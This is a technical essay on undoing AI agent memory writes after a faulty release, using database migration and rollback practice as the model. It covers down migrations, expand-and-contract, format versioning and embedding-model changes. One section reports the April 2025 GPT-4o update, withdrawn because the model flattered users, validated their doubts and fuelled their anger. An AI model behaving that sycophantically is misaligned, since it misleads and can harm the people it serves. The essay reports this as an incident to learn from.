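# Reverting what an AI agent has written: lessons from database migration and rollback practice

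## Why putting an old agent version back does not undo what the new one wrote

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling other software (its tools). Many agents also have *agent memory*, which is text, facts or summaries that the agent saves and reads back in later sessions. For example, a shop's support agent might save that a customer prefers email to phone calls. If a new version of an agent has a fault, its team can usually switch back to the previous version within minutes. But the memories the new version saved stay in the store, and the previous version starts reading them.

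Database engineers also face this problem, because restoring old program code does not restore old data. Over decades, they have developed ways to change a system that holds data and still be able to reverse the change. How far those methods apply to agents depends on a few basic ideas about databases and software releases.

### Schemas, migrations and canary releases

A *schema* is the declared structure of a database: its tables, columns, types and constraints. A shop's schema might declare a customer table with columns for name and last order date, and a rule that every customer has a unique number. If someone tries to store "last Tuesday" in the date column, the database immediately returns an error.

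A *database migration* is a planned change to a database's schema, its data or both. Suppose the shop's engineers merge a first-name column and a last-name column into a single full-name column. They write a script for the change, and they may also write a *down migration*, a script meant to reverse it. The down migration can recreate the two old columns but cannot reliably fill them, because nothing in "Mary Ann Lee" shows where the first name ends. Some teams never run down migrations and instead correct a bad change with another change, a practice called *forward-only migration*.

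Many teams use canary releases, which *Canary Release* (2014) describes as rolling a new version out slowly to a small subset of users before the rest get it. The definition in Google's *Canarying Releases* also includes a time limit and a comparison with the rest of the service (the "control") to help decide whether to continue the rollout. For agents, AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version at 5–10% of traffic and promoting it only when the quality metrics show no problems.

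A canary release limits how many users a fault reaches, but it does not by itself limit how long the fault lasts. If the new version writes to the live memory, its output can remain there for months after the trial ends.

### How an agent writes and reads memory

A deployed language model does not normally change between conversations, so anything that should carry over has to be stored outside the model and added as text to a later prompt. The *memory writer*, a model with its own prompt, turns a conversation into *memory records*, the individual items saved in agent memory. AWS documents two operations in its memory service. Extraction pulls information out of the raw conversation, and consolidation combines it with what the store already holds. A customer who once named a favourite shoe brand can then get a suggestion for that brand in a different conversation. Both operations run in the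 background after the service has stored the conversation, so records from a version's last few conversations can arrive after a team has withdrawn that version.

Reading is simpler. When the customer returns, the software searches the store for records that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt, alongside the agent's instructions and tool descriptions.

Unlike a database record, an agent's memory record is often a sentence or two of free text, with no schema that declares what the text means. Its meaning depends on the prompt and the tool descriptions, which change with every version. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A fraud-detection agent calls a tool that scores a transaction from 0 to 10 and gets back an 8, which is highly suspicious. Before the model sees the result, the team deploys a new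 version whose tool description gives the scale as 0 to 100. The model interprets the score as 8 out of 100 and lets the transaction through, without an error or a warning.

The two write for Restate, which makes software for long-running processes, and they recommend keeping every run on the version it started with. That seems right for a task in progress, but it helps much less with memory records, which outlast the run that produced them and are read by whatever version comes next.

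Most agents also keep no history that would help. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *ChronoMem* that agents typically only append to or overwrite their long-term memory, which makes it hard to see how a fact changed or to return to an earlier state. Research has also mostly focused on other operations. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, sorted 435 works on agents with persistent state by the operations they touch. Of these, 269 touch retrieval, 127 updating and 66 forgetting, while 27 expose any form of rollback. These counts are rough, because the survey does not cover the whole field and its rollback category includes both reverting a stored fact and undoing a payment. Still, the tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

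### Three meanings of "rollback"

Engineers use the one word for three different operations, and much of the trouble starts there.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies all together or not at all. The database can abort a transaction only before it commits, that is, before its changes become permanent. For example, if the machine fails after a bank transfer has taken money out of one account but before it has added the money to another, the database discards the unfinished transfer. Under the usual settings, no other program has seen it. An agent ordinarily commits each memory record as it saves it, so after a week of faulty writing there is no unfinished transaction to abort.

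**Redeploying old code** puts the previous version of the program back into service. For an agent, "code" includes the prompt and the settings. The AWS guidance recommends that teams version system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries, but its list does not include memory. It also recommends that they mark one version as known to be good and be able to restore it in under five minutes. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* describes a button that restores an earlier version's instructions, search rules and choice of knowledge bases (collections of documents that the agent can search). The button works only if those knowledge bases still exist. DigitalOcean does not discuss anything the agent itself has saved, or how to return the contents of the knowledge bases to an earlier state.

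To restore old data, the team replaces the current data with an earlier copy. This brings the old data back but discards everything saved since, whether or not it was sound. Su and colleagues compare several more selective tools, which have their own limits. A feature of Google's Vertex AI reverts a single memory record to an earlier revision, but only if the caller knows the revision's identifier. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers one session and does not change user-level data. Su and colleagues' own system, ChronoMem, saves a snapshot of a user's whole memory at every write and can direct all later reads to any earlier snapshot. It does not undo effects outside the memory.

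Successfully restoring one store may still not be enough. *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes an agent's state as spread over five systems, including the long-term memory, the index that finds text by similarity of meaning, the prompts and the tool configuration. Restoring only one of them leaves it inconsistent with the others.

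When someone announces during an incident that "we've rolled the agent back", they probably mean that they have redeployed the old version. Colleagues who take this to mean that everything is as it was last week are assuming that the data has been restored too.

### An old prompt among new memories

*The Rollback That Couldn't*, a post on the same blog, tianpan.co, gives an example of the mix-up. A new prompt makes an agent invent refund amounts. The team switches production back to last week's prompt in thirty seconds, and the agent gets worse.

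Restoring an old agent version doesn't restore the tools and memory it worked with. Last week's prompt refers to a tool named `lookup_order`, which another team renamed `orders.search` on Tuesday, so the model either fails to find it or calls whichever tool has the closest name. The memory store has also filled up with summaries of customers' preferences in the new prompt's format, and under the old prompt the model takes them for instructions from the user. If a summary reads "Cancel if the price goes up," the model may cancel the subscription, because only the new prompt explained that such lines sum up what a customer has talked about.

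The team tested a particular combination of prompt, tools and memory before each release. With an old and a new form of each, there are eight possible combinations, and the team has tested only the all-old and all-new ones. Putting back only the old prompt produces one of the six untested combinations. In practice there are more than eight, because the memory store always holds a mixture of old and new records, and their proportions change with every conversation.

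Such a fault is also hard to find. The prompt team tries the current prompt with the current tools and sees nothing wrong, the platform team replays valid tool calls, and the team that runs the memory store finds no corruption. The failure appears only when the old prompt is used with the new records.

tianpan.co presents this as an illustration and cites no incident or measurement, so it gives no idea of how often teams run into it. The mechanism needs few assumptions, though. It requires only that two versions write or read records differently and that nothing checks which version wrote what.

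### The GPT-4o withdrawal of April 2025

One well-known withdrawal shows how little the public may learn about undoing what a new version wrote. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations and a trial on a small number of users had both looked good. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

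The update changed when GPT-4o saves memories, according to OpenAI's release notes for 25 April. In the longer post, dated 2 May, OpenAI said that better use of memory was one of the changes that may have combined to cause the problem. It also said that a user's memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI did not say what happened to the memories that the withdrawn version had saved. Neither its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, nor the 29 April release note recording the reversal mentions memory. The company may have cleaned up the records without announcing it, checked them and found nothing wrong, or left them alone.

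According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), as updated on 10 April 2025, ChatGPT draws on both saved memories and insights gathered from all past conversations for paying subscribers. Deleting a conversation does not erase the memories saved from it. By that description, the restored model could draw on conversations in which the withdrawn model had written the replies, even where the withdrawn model had saved no memory. Within about five days, the same users' memories could have been used by the new model, then by the new model with an amended system prompt, and then by the old model again.

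### An invented support agent

An invented example gives the problem a size. No real company or data set stands behind its figures.

A support agent serves 100,000 customers, and 2% of them contact it each day. The agent writes 4 memory records per contact, one of which replaces an older record. Version A is live, and the team tests version B on 5% of customers (5,000 people) for 7 days. Version B's only fault is that in 10% of its records, it notes a refund as promised when the customer only asked for one.

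| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per day, all customers | 100,000 × 2% | 2,000 |
| Records per day, all customers | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 |
| Version B's contacts during the trial | 5,000 × 2% × 7 | 700 |
| Version B's records during the trial | 700 × 4 | 2,800 |
| Older records that version B replaced | 700 × 1 | 700 |
| Version B's faulty records | 2,800 × 10% | 280 |
| Version A's records in the same week | 95,000 × 2% × 7 × 4 | 53,200 |

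One customer in the trial receives a cracked kettle and asks whether she can have a refund. Version B correctly replies that a colleague will look into it, but its memory writer saves "Refund promised for kettle." At the end of the week the team notices the fault and switches all customers back to version A. Version A adds no false promises of its own, but when the customer writes again some days later, it retrieves the record and tells her that the refund is on its way. Version A would still pass every test the team ran before its release, because none of those tests contained a false record.

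The 280 faulty records belong to at most 280 customers. At 2% a day, up to five or six of them contact version A daily in the first days after the withdrawal.

Restoring the whole store to its state before the trial would remove all 280 faulty records, but it would also discard the other 55,720 records of that week, most of which version A wrote for customers who never dealt with version B. Deleting only version B's records would lose just 2,520 sound records, but the team can do this only if each record names the version that wrote it. Deletion also does not bring back the 700 older records that version B replaced. If the store overwrites earlier text instead of keeping it, the team has nothing to restore them from.

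## Deciding before release which writes can be undone

Whether the support team can recover the 700 records that version B replaced depends on what it saved before version B started writing. Database engineers also have to decide what to save whenever they plan a migration, and for years they have disagreed about whether a down migration is the right preparation.

### The dispute over down migrations

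*The Hard Truth about GitOps and Database Rollbacks* (Tamir, 2024) gives a typical pair of scripts. The "up" script adds a column for a short biography to a table of users, and the "down" script drops the column.

OpenStack, an open-source project that makes cloud software, stopped pairing upgrade scripts with downgrade scripts. According to OpenStack's *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations*, many of the project's migrations rewrite data to fit the new schema, which is often difficult or impossible to reverse. Developers had done relatively little testing of the downgrade scripts, and there was no demand for them. The project decided that its tools should reject any attempt to move to a lower schema version. It advises operators who need to go back to restore a known-good copy of the database.

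Restoring a copy has its own risks when another system still holds records of what happened after the copy was made. Walker, in *Pitfalls with SQL rollbacks and automated database deployments*, describes a lender that kept loan applications and loan decisions in separate databases. In a test environment, the team restored only the applications. When a user resubmitted an approved loan, the decision system still had the earlier submission on record, so it treated the new one as a second request and rejected it as fraudulent.

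Atlas, which sells a schema-management tool, argues against preparing down scripts at all. Its case comes from an engineer who worked on projects with thousands of them and never ran one on a real system. The company also interviewed engineers in many industries and found only one team that routinely ran down scripts in production, and that team was unhappy with how it worked. Atlas has a commercial interest and does not say how many people it interviewed, but OpenStack had found no demand for down scripts either.

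The engineer's main objection is that a team writes the down script before it knows how the migration will go. If a migration that should add two columns fails after adding one, the down script tries to drop both and fails too, leaving the database in a state nobody planned for. Tamir, who also works on Atlas, adds that a team redeploying last week's release gets last week's files, which don't include the script that reverses this week's migration. Most tools then silently leave the database as it is.

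Atlas instead offers a command that works out the reversal when someone needs it. The command starts from the current state of the database, so it can handle half-finished migrations and missing files. Before dropping a column or table, it checks that the column or table is empty. If users have already filled the new column, the check fails, and the team still has to decide what to do with their data.

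Prisma, which makes database tools, has no down scripts either. Its *Rollbacks and recovery* describes a rollback as a new migration that takes the database from its current state to an earlier one. Prisma compares this to `git revert` in the version-control system Git, which adds a change that cancels an earlier one, rather than `git reset`, which removes the earlier change from the history. If the new migration drops a column, Prisma advises developers to copy any data they need somewhere else first.

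*Implementing a roll back strategy*, from Redgate, another maker of database tools, supports both rolling back and rolling forward, depending on the situation. If a database has moved from version 3 to version 4, rolling back returns it to version 3, as if version 4 had never existed. Rolling forward creates a version 5 with the same structure as version 3. Redgate generally prefers rolling forward on a live production database because it is simpler and keeps a full record of the changes. Rolling back suits a database that has not yet reopened to users, or a migration so harmful that no other copy of the database should ever go through it. Neither method recovers the data in a dropped column, so the team needs a backup for that.

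### Why GitLab still requires reversible migrations

Hundreds of thousands of organisations run GitLab's software-development platform. GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* requires developers to write reversible migrations so that it is possible to downgrade if a release turns out to have a vulnerability or a bug. Developers must also add a comment describing how they tested the reversal.

In practice, GitLab hardly relies on the scripts for this. When a migration causes trouble on its own production systems, its engineers roll forward. It advises organisations that run their own copy of GitLab to restore the backup they took before upgrading. The down scripts mainly help developers who switch between branches and need their local database to match. So GitLab and Prisma largely agree about production data but disagree about whether a reverse script is worth writing for other reasons.

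One good reason to write a down script, the script that reverses a migration, is that it forces the developer to find out whether the change is reversible. GitLab requires a down script even for migrations that destroy information about the old data. In those cases the script does nothing, and a comment in it explains why the changes can't be reversed. GitLab regards such migrations as inherently risky and asks for extra steps before review, so the team learns about the problem before the release rather than during an incident.

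GitLab also plans its releases around which writes can be undone. Its engineers put clean-up work, such as removing unused columns, into *post-deployment migrations*, which run after the new code is in place. These used to run at the end of every deployment. According to GitLab's *The post-deploy migrations execution is changing* (2022), a package that included one could not be rolled back, whatever had caused the incident. GitLab now runs them separately, up to about once a day. According to GitLab's *Deployments*, release managers postpone them when they want to be able to go back to the previous code.

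In 2026 GitLab went further and barred post-deployment migrations from security fixes by default. GitLab's *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases* gives the numbers behind the decision. When engineers can't roll back, they usually have to prepare and deploy a new fix, which takes at least six hours. Only 16 of about 1,274 security fixes had included a post-deployment migration, and the migration itself was the fix in only one of them, so the rule affects few fixes.

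Walker recommends rolling forward in nearly every case, but the team in Walker's account could get a fix through all four of its environments in under 30 minutes. Working out how to reverse a database change safely would have taken two hours or more. A forward-only policy suits a team that can ship a fix that fast. GitLab, which needs six hours, has good reason to keep rollback possible.

### An exact test

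The argument is easier to settle for one particular change, because reversibility has an exact definition. Let s be the state of the database before a change f, so that f(s) is its state just afterwards. A team can undo f if some reverse change g meets two conditions. The *round-trip condition* is that g(f(s)) = s for every old state s that could occur. The *new-data condition* is that g also turns data written after the change into data that is valid under the old schema, without losing or altering anything the old schema can store.

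Merging first-name and last-name columns into one fails the round-trip condition, because "Mary Ann" plus "Lee" and "Mary" plus "Ann Lee" both become "Mary Ann Lee". Any change that turns two different old states into the same new state fails for the same reason. Keeping the two old columns solves the problem for existing customers. But a customer who registers after the change may enter only a full name, so the new-data condition still fails unless the new program keeps filling the old columns.

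**Adding a column** meets both conditions. To return to the old state, g only has to drop the column, and rows added since then will fit the old schema. But dropping the column deletes whatever users typed into it. The old program never read that data, so it runs as before, but users will notice the loss if the team releases the feature again. Walker gives the example of a column that hundreds of users have been filling for two days. Prisma's advice to copy the data first is meant for such cases.

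**Widening a column from int to bigint** meets the round-trip condition because every old value fits the new type and converts back unchanged. It meets the new-data condition only until a row arrives with a number too large for int, which in most databases means above 2,147,483,647. Teams often widen a column because it is nearly full, so they may not have long to revert. If the highest number is 7 million below the limit and the table gains a million rows a day, the team can go back for about a week.

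Redgate's *Rollbacks, Undos and Undonts* warns of the same problem with text. One of its sample migrations widens a column for city names to 40 characters, and the undo script sets it back to 20. The undo script works until someone enters San Fernando del Valle de Catamarca, an Argentine city whose name has 35 characters.

Mashraki claims in *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database* that once production traffic has written data under the new schema, the down script no longer describes a state that the team can return to. This is right for merged names and for a bigint column that holds values too large for its old type. It is too sweeping for an added column, or for a bigint column whose values all still fit the old type.

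Both conditions apply only if f finished. If it stopped halfway, the database is in neither s nor f(s), and g may fail. Redgate therefore distinguishes undo scripts, which start from a known version, from rollback scripts, which check each table and column and reverse only the changes they find.

A team can always meet the round-trip condition by saving enough beforehand, if necessary a complete copy of s. It cannot meet the new-data condition this way, because that data does not exist yet. Instead, either the new program must write in a form that the old schema can hold, or something must keep the old table up to date after the change. Vitess, a system for running large MySQL databases, uses the second method to revert migrations.

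### Six kinds of memory write

To apply the test to an agent, let s be everything the agent has stored about one customer, and let f be a single write. Five common kinds of write change the stored text. A sixth, *re-embedding*, changes only how the software finds it. The software finds relevant records by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If a team switches embedding models, it has to compute a new list for every record.

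| Write | Example | Reversible if the team saves nothing extra? | What to save beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | The agent adds "Refund promised for kettle." | Only if the team can find the record | The record's identifier and author version |
| Overwrite | "Prefers phone" replaces "Prefers email" | No | The old text, its author version and its date |
| Merge | "Size 9 shoes" and "Likes running" become "Runner, size 9" | No | Every source record, and the new fact as it stood before the merge |
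| Summarise | One paragraph replaces 20 records | No | All 20 records, with links from the summary to each |
| Delete | The agent removes "Allergic to wool" | No | The whole record, its author version, and which version deleted it |
| Re-embed | The team computes new embeddings from the same text | Yes, while the old model is still available | The text and the old model's exact version; the old embeddings too, if the provider may withdraw the model |

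In the support agent's trial, version B's 2,800 records consist of 2,100 appends and 700 overwrites. Deleting the appended records undoes the appends, if the team can identify them. The memory service described in Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* lets a team attach its own labels, such as the agent version, to the revisions the service generates. The service described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* attributes each agent write to a session, so a team using it would need its own list of which version ran each session.

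Both services save a copy of a record's text by default whenever the record changes, so overwrites can be undone for as long as the services keep the copies. The copies need little storage. The support agent overwrites 2,000 records a day across all customers, and at 200 characters each, a month of old text is about 12 MB.

Undoing a merge takes more preparation. Suppose the store says "Prefers email" and version B merges in its false note, giving "Prefers email; refund promised for kettle." Deleting the record would lose the preference. Restoring the old text works only until the memory writer merges in another fact, such as a new address, which would then be lost. Google's service keeps the newly extracted fact beside the merged text in each revision, so a team can rebuild the record without the false one.

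Summaries leave out detail on purpose, and a model that summarises the same records again may word the result differently, so the team has to keep the original records. Anthropic's consolidation feature reads one store without changing it and writes the result to a new one, so the team can switch back until it deletes the original store.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends mainly on how long the old text is kept. In Google's service, the revisions of a deleted record are available for only 48 hours, although other revisions last 365 days by default. If version B had deleted records throughout its seven-day trial and the team had withdrawn it at the end, the team could have recovered only the records deleted in the last two days. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, including those of deleted records, which is long enough for this trial but not for a fault that the team notices two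 months later. Before starting the trial, the team should compare the retention period with how long it expects to need the old versions.

Re-embedding leaves the text intact, but undoing it takes work. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so the old search cannot find records that have only a new embedding. Before reverting, the team has to run the old model on everything the agent has saved since the switch.

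Teams that have saved everything in the table can still violate the new-data condition. Suppose version B wrongly changes "Prefers email" to "Prefers phone". After version B is withdrawn, the customer tells version A that she prefers text messages, and version A updates the record. A clean-up script that restores "Prefers email" without checking the current text would erase her correct preference. The script should restore the old text only if version B's text is still there. Anthropic's store supports this check by letting an update include a fingerprint of the text it expects to replace. The store applies the update only if the fingerprint matches.

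Before release, the team can follow GitLab's example and record whether each kind of write can be undone, with a plain explanation for any that can't. It can also postpone the irreversible ones. For the support agent, version B could append freely during the trial, while the team holds back merges, summaries and deletions until it no longer expects to withdraw the version. The store would hold more duplicates for a week, but that is a small drawback compared with losing the ability to go back. Without the delay, a single bad merge could block a rollback needed for an unrelated fault, as GitLab's clean-up migrations once did.

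### What forward-only means for agent memory

For agent memory, forward-only means that a correction is a new write and the store keeps the old value with the version that wrote it.

Anthropic's store already works this way. It has no restore operation, so to go back, a team fetches the old text and writes it to the record again as the newest version. The history then contains the original, the fault and the correction. ChronoMem, the snapshot system by Su and colleagues, behaves more like `git reset`: when it returns to an earlier snapshot, it drops the later versions from its history. That makes it harder for a team to find out afterwards what the faulty version wrote, or to recover the correct records it produced.

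A new write can also be more accurate than an exact undo. The customer with the cracked kettle had no record about a refund before she contacted version B, which then saved a false promise. Deleting that record would return the memory store exactly to its old state, but version A would have no record that she had asked about a refund. A correction could read "Asked for a refund for a cracked kettle; a colleague is looking into it." To write that, a person or a sound memory writer has to go back to the saved conversation.

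Once a correcting database migration has moved a program to a new column, the program no longer reads the old one. In an agent's memory store, however, a search can return both the faulty record and its correction, and the model may use either. Each record therefore needs a field that names its replacement, and the search has to leave out any record where that field is filled.

Simply adding facts, then, prevents some losses but is not enough. Mem0, which makes memory software for agents, used to let its algorithm update or delete records while extracting new facts, but the algorithm now only adds facts. Mem0 reports that overwrites had sometimes erased key information and that deletions had sometimes removed facts that would matter later. It also reports gains of 20 and 26 points on two memory benchmarks, but it redesigned extraction, storage and retrieval at the same time, so it is unclear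 how much the add-only rule contributed.

A team cannot keep every old value when a customer has the right to have her data erased, because it has to remove the text from the history as well as from the current record. Anthropic's store has a redaction operation that removes the text of an old version but keeps the information about who changed it and when. It does not work on the current version of a live record, so the team first has to write a new version or delete the record. Redaction is deliberately irreversible, and the team should list it that way before release.

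## Making stored memories readable by both the old and the new version

Saving old text before a release lets a team undo overwrites and deletions, but it doesn't help the old version read what the new version has added. For that, both versions must be able to use the same store for a while. Database engineers usually do this with a method called *expand and contract*, in which they add the new structure beside the old one, move readers and writers over to it, and then remove the old structure.

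### Renaming a column in six steps

Suppose the shop wants to rename the `tel` column in its customer table to `phone`. A single command can do it, but every copy of the program that still reads `tel` will then fail. A large service always has such copies for a while, because it updates only a few servers at a time.

Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides this kind of change into six phases. Its example splits one name column into two, but a rename goes through the same phases. How hard it is to revert a rename depends on what the old and new columns hold at that point.

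| Step | What the team does | What going back costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds an empty `phone` column | Almost nothing. The old program never reads the column |
| 2 | Deploys a program that writes each number to both columns and still reads `tel` | Redeploying the old program, and emptying `phone` before a second attempt |
| 3 | Copies existing numbers from `tel` to `phone` in small batches (the backfill) | Only the copying work. `tel` has not changed |
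| 4 | Switches reads to `phone` and still writes both | Switching reads back. `tel` is still up to date |
| 5 | Stops writing `tel` | Copying every number that has changed since this step back to `tel` |
| 6 | Drops `tel` | Recreating the column and refilling it from `phone` before the old program can run |

Step 2 can miss changes when a team goes back to the old program and then tries the migration again. Suppose a customer changes her number while the old program is back in service, and the program updates only `tel`. Microsoft's backfill script fills only rows where a new column is empty. On the second attempt, a script like that would skip her row because `phone` still holds her old number, and after step 4 the shop would ring that number. Emptying `phone` before the second attempt prevents this.

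Up to step 4, the team can return to the old program without changing any data. From step 5, the old column becomes more outdated every day. If 100 customers a day change their numbers and the team goes back after ten days, the old program shows 1,000 customers' former numbers, without an error, unless someone first copies the new ones into the old column. A reader's comment under Microsoft's article adds that new registrations can start to fail at step 5 if the schema requires a value in the old column.

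After step 6 the old program can't run at all. *Online Schema Migrations*, Bayer's proposal for OpenStack's networking software, therefore puts removals in separate scripts, which run only when every machine uses the new schema alone and all the data has moved. Bayer counts new constraints among the safe additions, which seems too generous, because a constraint that requires a value in `phone` would reject every customer the old program registers. Microsoft leaves its new columns optional at first, because existing rows have no values for them yet, and decides on stricter constraints only after the backfill.

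### Amazon's two deployments

Expand and contract keeps the same value in two places. Amazon describes a way to change a storage format with only one copy of the data, by upgrading the readers before the writers. In its example, a team wants to switch a service from saving files as XML to saving them as JSON, another text format. If the team made the change in one deployment, the upgraded servers would start saving files that servers still running the old version couldn't read.

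Amazon makes two deployments instead. The first, Prepare, lets every server read JSON as well as XML, while all of them continue to write XML. The second, Activate, makes the servers write JSON. If Activate goes wrong, the team returns to the prepared program, which can still read the JSON files already in the store.

The team can undo Prepare before Activate begins, and it can undo Activate afterwards. But it can't undo both, because the original program can't read the JSON files that Activate has left in the store. Amazon therefore waits between the two deployments, usually for a few days, until it is confident that nobody will need the original program. It calls this wait the bake period. It also checks that every server has taken the Prepare deployment, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy.

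Even after Activate has succeeded, the program has to keep its ability to read XML until a backfill has rewritten every old file.

Amazon stores a format version with the data, numbered independently of the program's version. A server can then choose the right way to read each item, and operators can count how many items of each version the service reads and writes.

Where feasible, Amazon's programs also preserve fields they don't recognise. Suppose a new program adds a delivery note to each order, and a server still running the old program then changes an order's address. If the old program wrote back only the fields it recognised, it would erase the note. Amazon says that preserving unrecognised fields lets it add a field without needing two deployments.

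### Preparing version A for version B's records

The same order works for a change in memory format. Suppose the shop's team wants version B to split each customer request into two parts: a short text, such as "Refund for kettle", and a `status` field that holds `asked`, `promised` or `settled`. Version A passes only the text to its model, so the model would read "Refund for kettle" with no sign of whether anyone had agreed to the refund, and might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

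So the team first deploys a prepared version A, which reads the new records but still writes the old kind. The team can prepare it by adding a paragraph to its prompt that explains the field. It is safer to have ordinary code turn the two parts into a sentence ("The customer asked for a refund for a kettle. Nobody has promised one.") before the model sees them, because code does this the same way every time. Using code this way works only where the field has a fixed list of values.

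The prepared version A is a new version, so it needs its own bake period. In three days it would handle 6,000 contacts. But no records from version B exist yet, so those contacts can show only that the preparation hasn't damaged ordinary work. The team has to test separately whether version A reads version B's records correctly.

By the time version B starts writing, the team must have marked the prepared version A as the known good version. If someone restored the original out of habit during an incident, it would read a week of version B's records, 2,800 in all, without their status.

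Just as Amazon checks every server, the team needs to prepare everything that reads the agent's memory before version B writes anything. Besides the agent itself, that usually includes the background job that consolidates records, and it may include a second agent or the screen where staff look up customers.

Preserving unknown fields is harder for an agent, because a memory writer that rewrites a whole record will probably drop any field its prompt doesn't mention. The surrounding software can copy those fields across instead, but they may no longer fit the new text. Suppose version B saved "Refund for kettle" with the status `asked`, and version A, back in service, changes the text to "Refund for kettle paid on Friday". If the software keeps the old status, the record contradicts itself. The team can avoid this by storing a fingerprint of the text beside the status and ignoring the status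 once the text no longer matches.

A change of format can also be easy to miss. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers signal to each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives nothing for that long. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. The signal looks the same, but servers running the old program start cutting off servers running the new one. Changing an agent's prompt can cause a similar fault. If version A's prompt defines a "regular customer" as someone with three orders a year and version B's raises the number to ten, both versions save "Regular customer", but the label means different things. The format version should therefore change whenever the meaning of a record changes, even if its layout stays the same.

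The backfill is the weakest part of the analogy. Splitting full names by script is already unreliable, and old memory records are harder to backfill because a record containing only "Kettle refund" doesn't include its status. A model told to fill in the status would have to guess, and the guess would look like a recorded fact. It is better to leave the status empty and keep the code that reads old records.

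### Changing the embedding model

Changing the embedding model is the closest match to a schema change, because the new model can compute every embedding directly from the stored text.

The old and new embeddings can't share one index (the structure that the software searches). If the two models produce lists of numbers of different lengths, a database will normally reject the mixture. If the lengths match, nothing fails visibly. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured this case with two versions of one embedding model, both producing lists of 1,024 numbers. They split scripted histories into chunks, searched for the eight most relevant chunks for each question, and had two language models answer from them.

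| Index | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All embeddings from the old model | 42.6% |
| Half from the old model, half from the new | 47.5% |
| All embeddings from the new model | 54.5% |

The half-converted index did better than the old one but missed almost 60% of the possible gain, and the system reported no error. The two versions were closely related, so mixing unrelated models would probably do worse. In *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025), queries from a new model, run on an index built entirely with an older model, found only 59–72% of what they found in the new model's own index.

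The safe way to change embedding models follows the steps of the column rename. The team builds a second index, embeds each new record with both models, backfills the older records and tests the new index before switching searches to it. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rebuild as standard practice. To go back, the team switches searches to the old index, which is complete as long as the agent has kept embedding new records with the old model. Deletions must also reach both indexes, or switching back would make deleted records searchable again.

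Some researchers have tried to avoid this work. Vejendla's adapter is a small function that converts a query from the new model's form into the old one's, so the old index can stay. It recovered 95–99% of the new model's results in ordinary upgrades. Zhao and colleagues argue that adapters should instead be compared with the old model, which a team can keep using without doing anything. In one of their upgrades, the new model raised the share of relevant passages among the top ten results from 83% to 88%. An adapter would have to keep about 95% of the new model's performance to equal the old model, and the best of five kinds kept 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model on only one, by less than half a percentage point.

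The objection is convincing, and it matters particularly for rollback. If an adapter performs worse than the old model, the team should never have deployed it and gains by rolling it back.

Zhao and colleagues found another method more promising. It uses the old index to pick 50 candidates for each query, embeds any that lack a new embedding, and ranks them with the new model. In the same upgrade, it came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model after embedding about 26% of the collection. The method slows queries, and it doesn't reduce the total work because the team can't retire the old index until the new model has embedded everything.

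The support agent doesn't need any of these shortcuts. It adds about 6,000 records a day, so it holds about 2.2 million after a year. On a single graphics card, Zhao and colleagues embedded 50 passages in 31 to 187 milliseconds. At that speed, the backfill would take 23 minutes to 2.3 hours. A second set of 1,024-number embeddings would take up about 9 GB. The shortcuts start to make sense at hundreds of millions of documents, where a full rebuild takes days.

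### When one model reads another's memories

Unlike an embedding change, a change to free-text memories has no correct result that the team can compute. A database rejects a malformed value, but a language model accepts any sentence and produces an answer even if it misinterprets the text.

Several recent experiments have had one model use memories that another wrote, and some also compared the result with the reader's own memories.

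Goyal and Ray scripted 48 histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't know them from its training, and a program could score them exactly. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each condensed the histories into free-form notes and then answered questions from both sets.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent on 97 simulated bank customer service tasks, with four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and saved a rule for next time. The researchers then froze the memory store each model had built and let the other model read it. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

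In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on three benchmarks, giving them general lessons that a model had drawn from other kinds of coding tasks.

| Study | Reader | Writer of the other memories | No memory | Reader's own memories | Other model's memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Ray | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | about 0% | 37.6% | 47.5% |
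| Goyal and Ray | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
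| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

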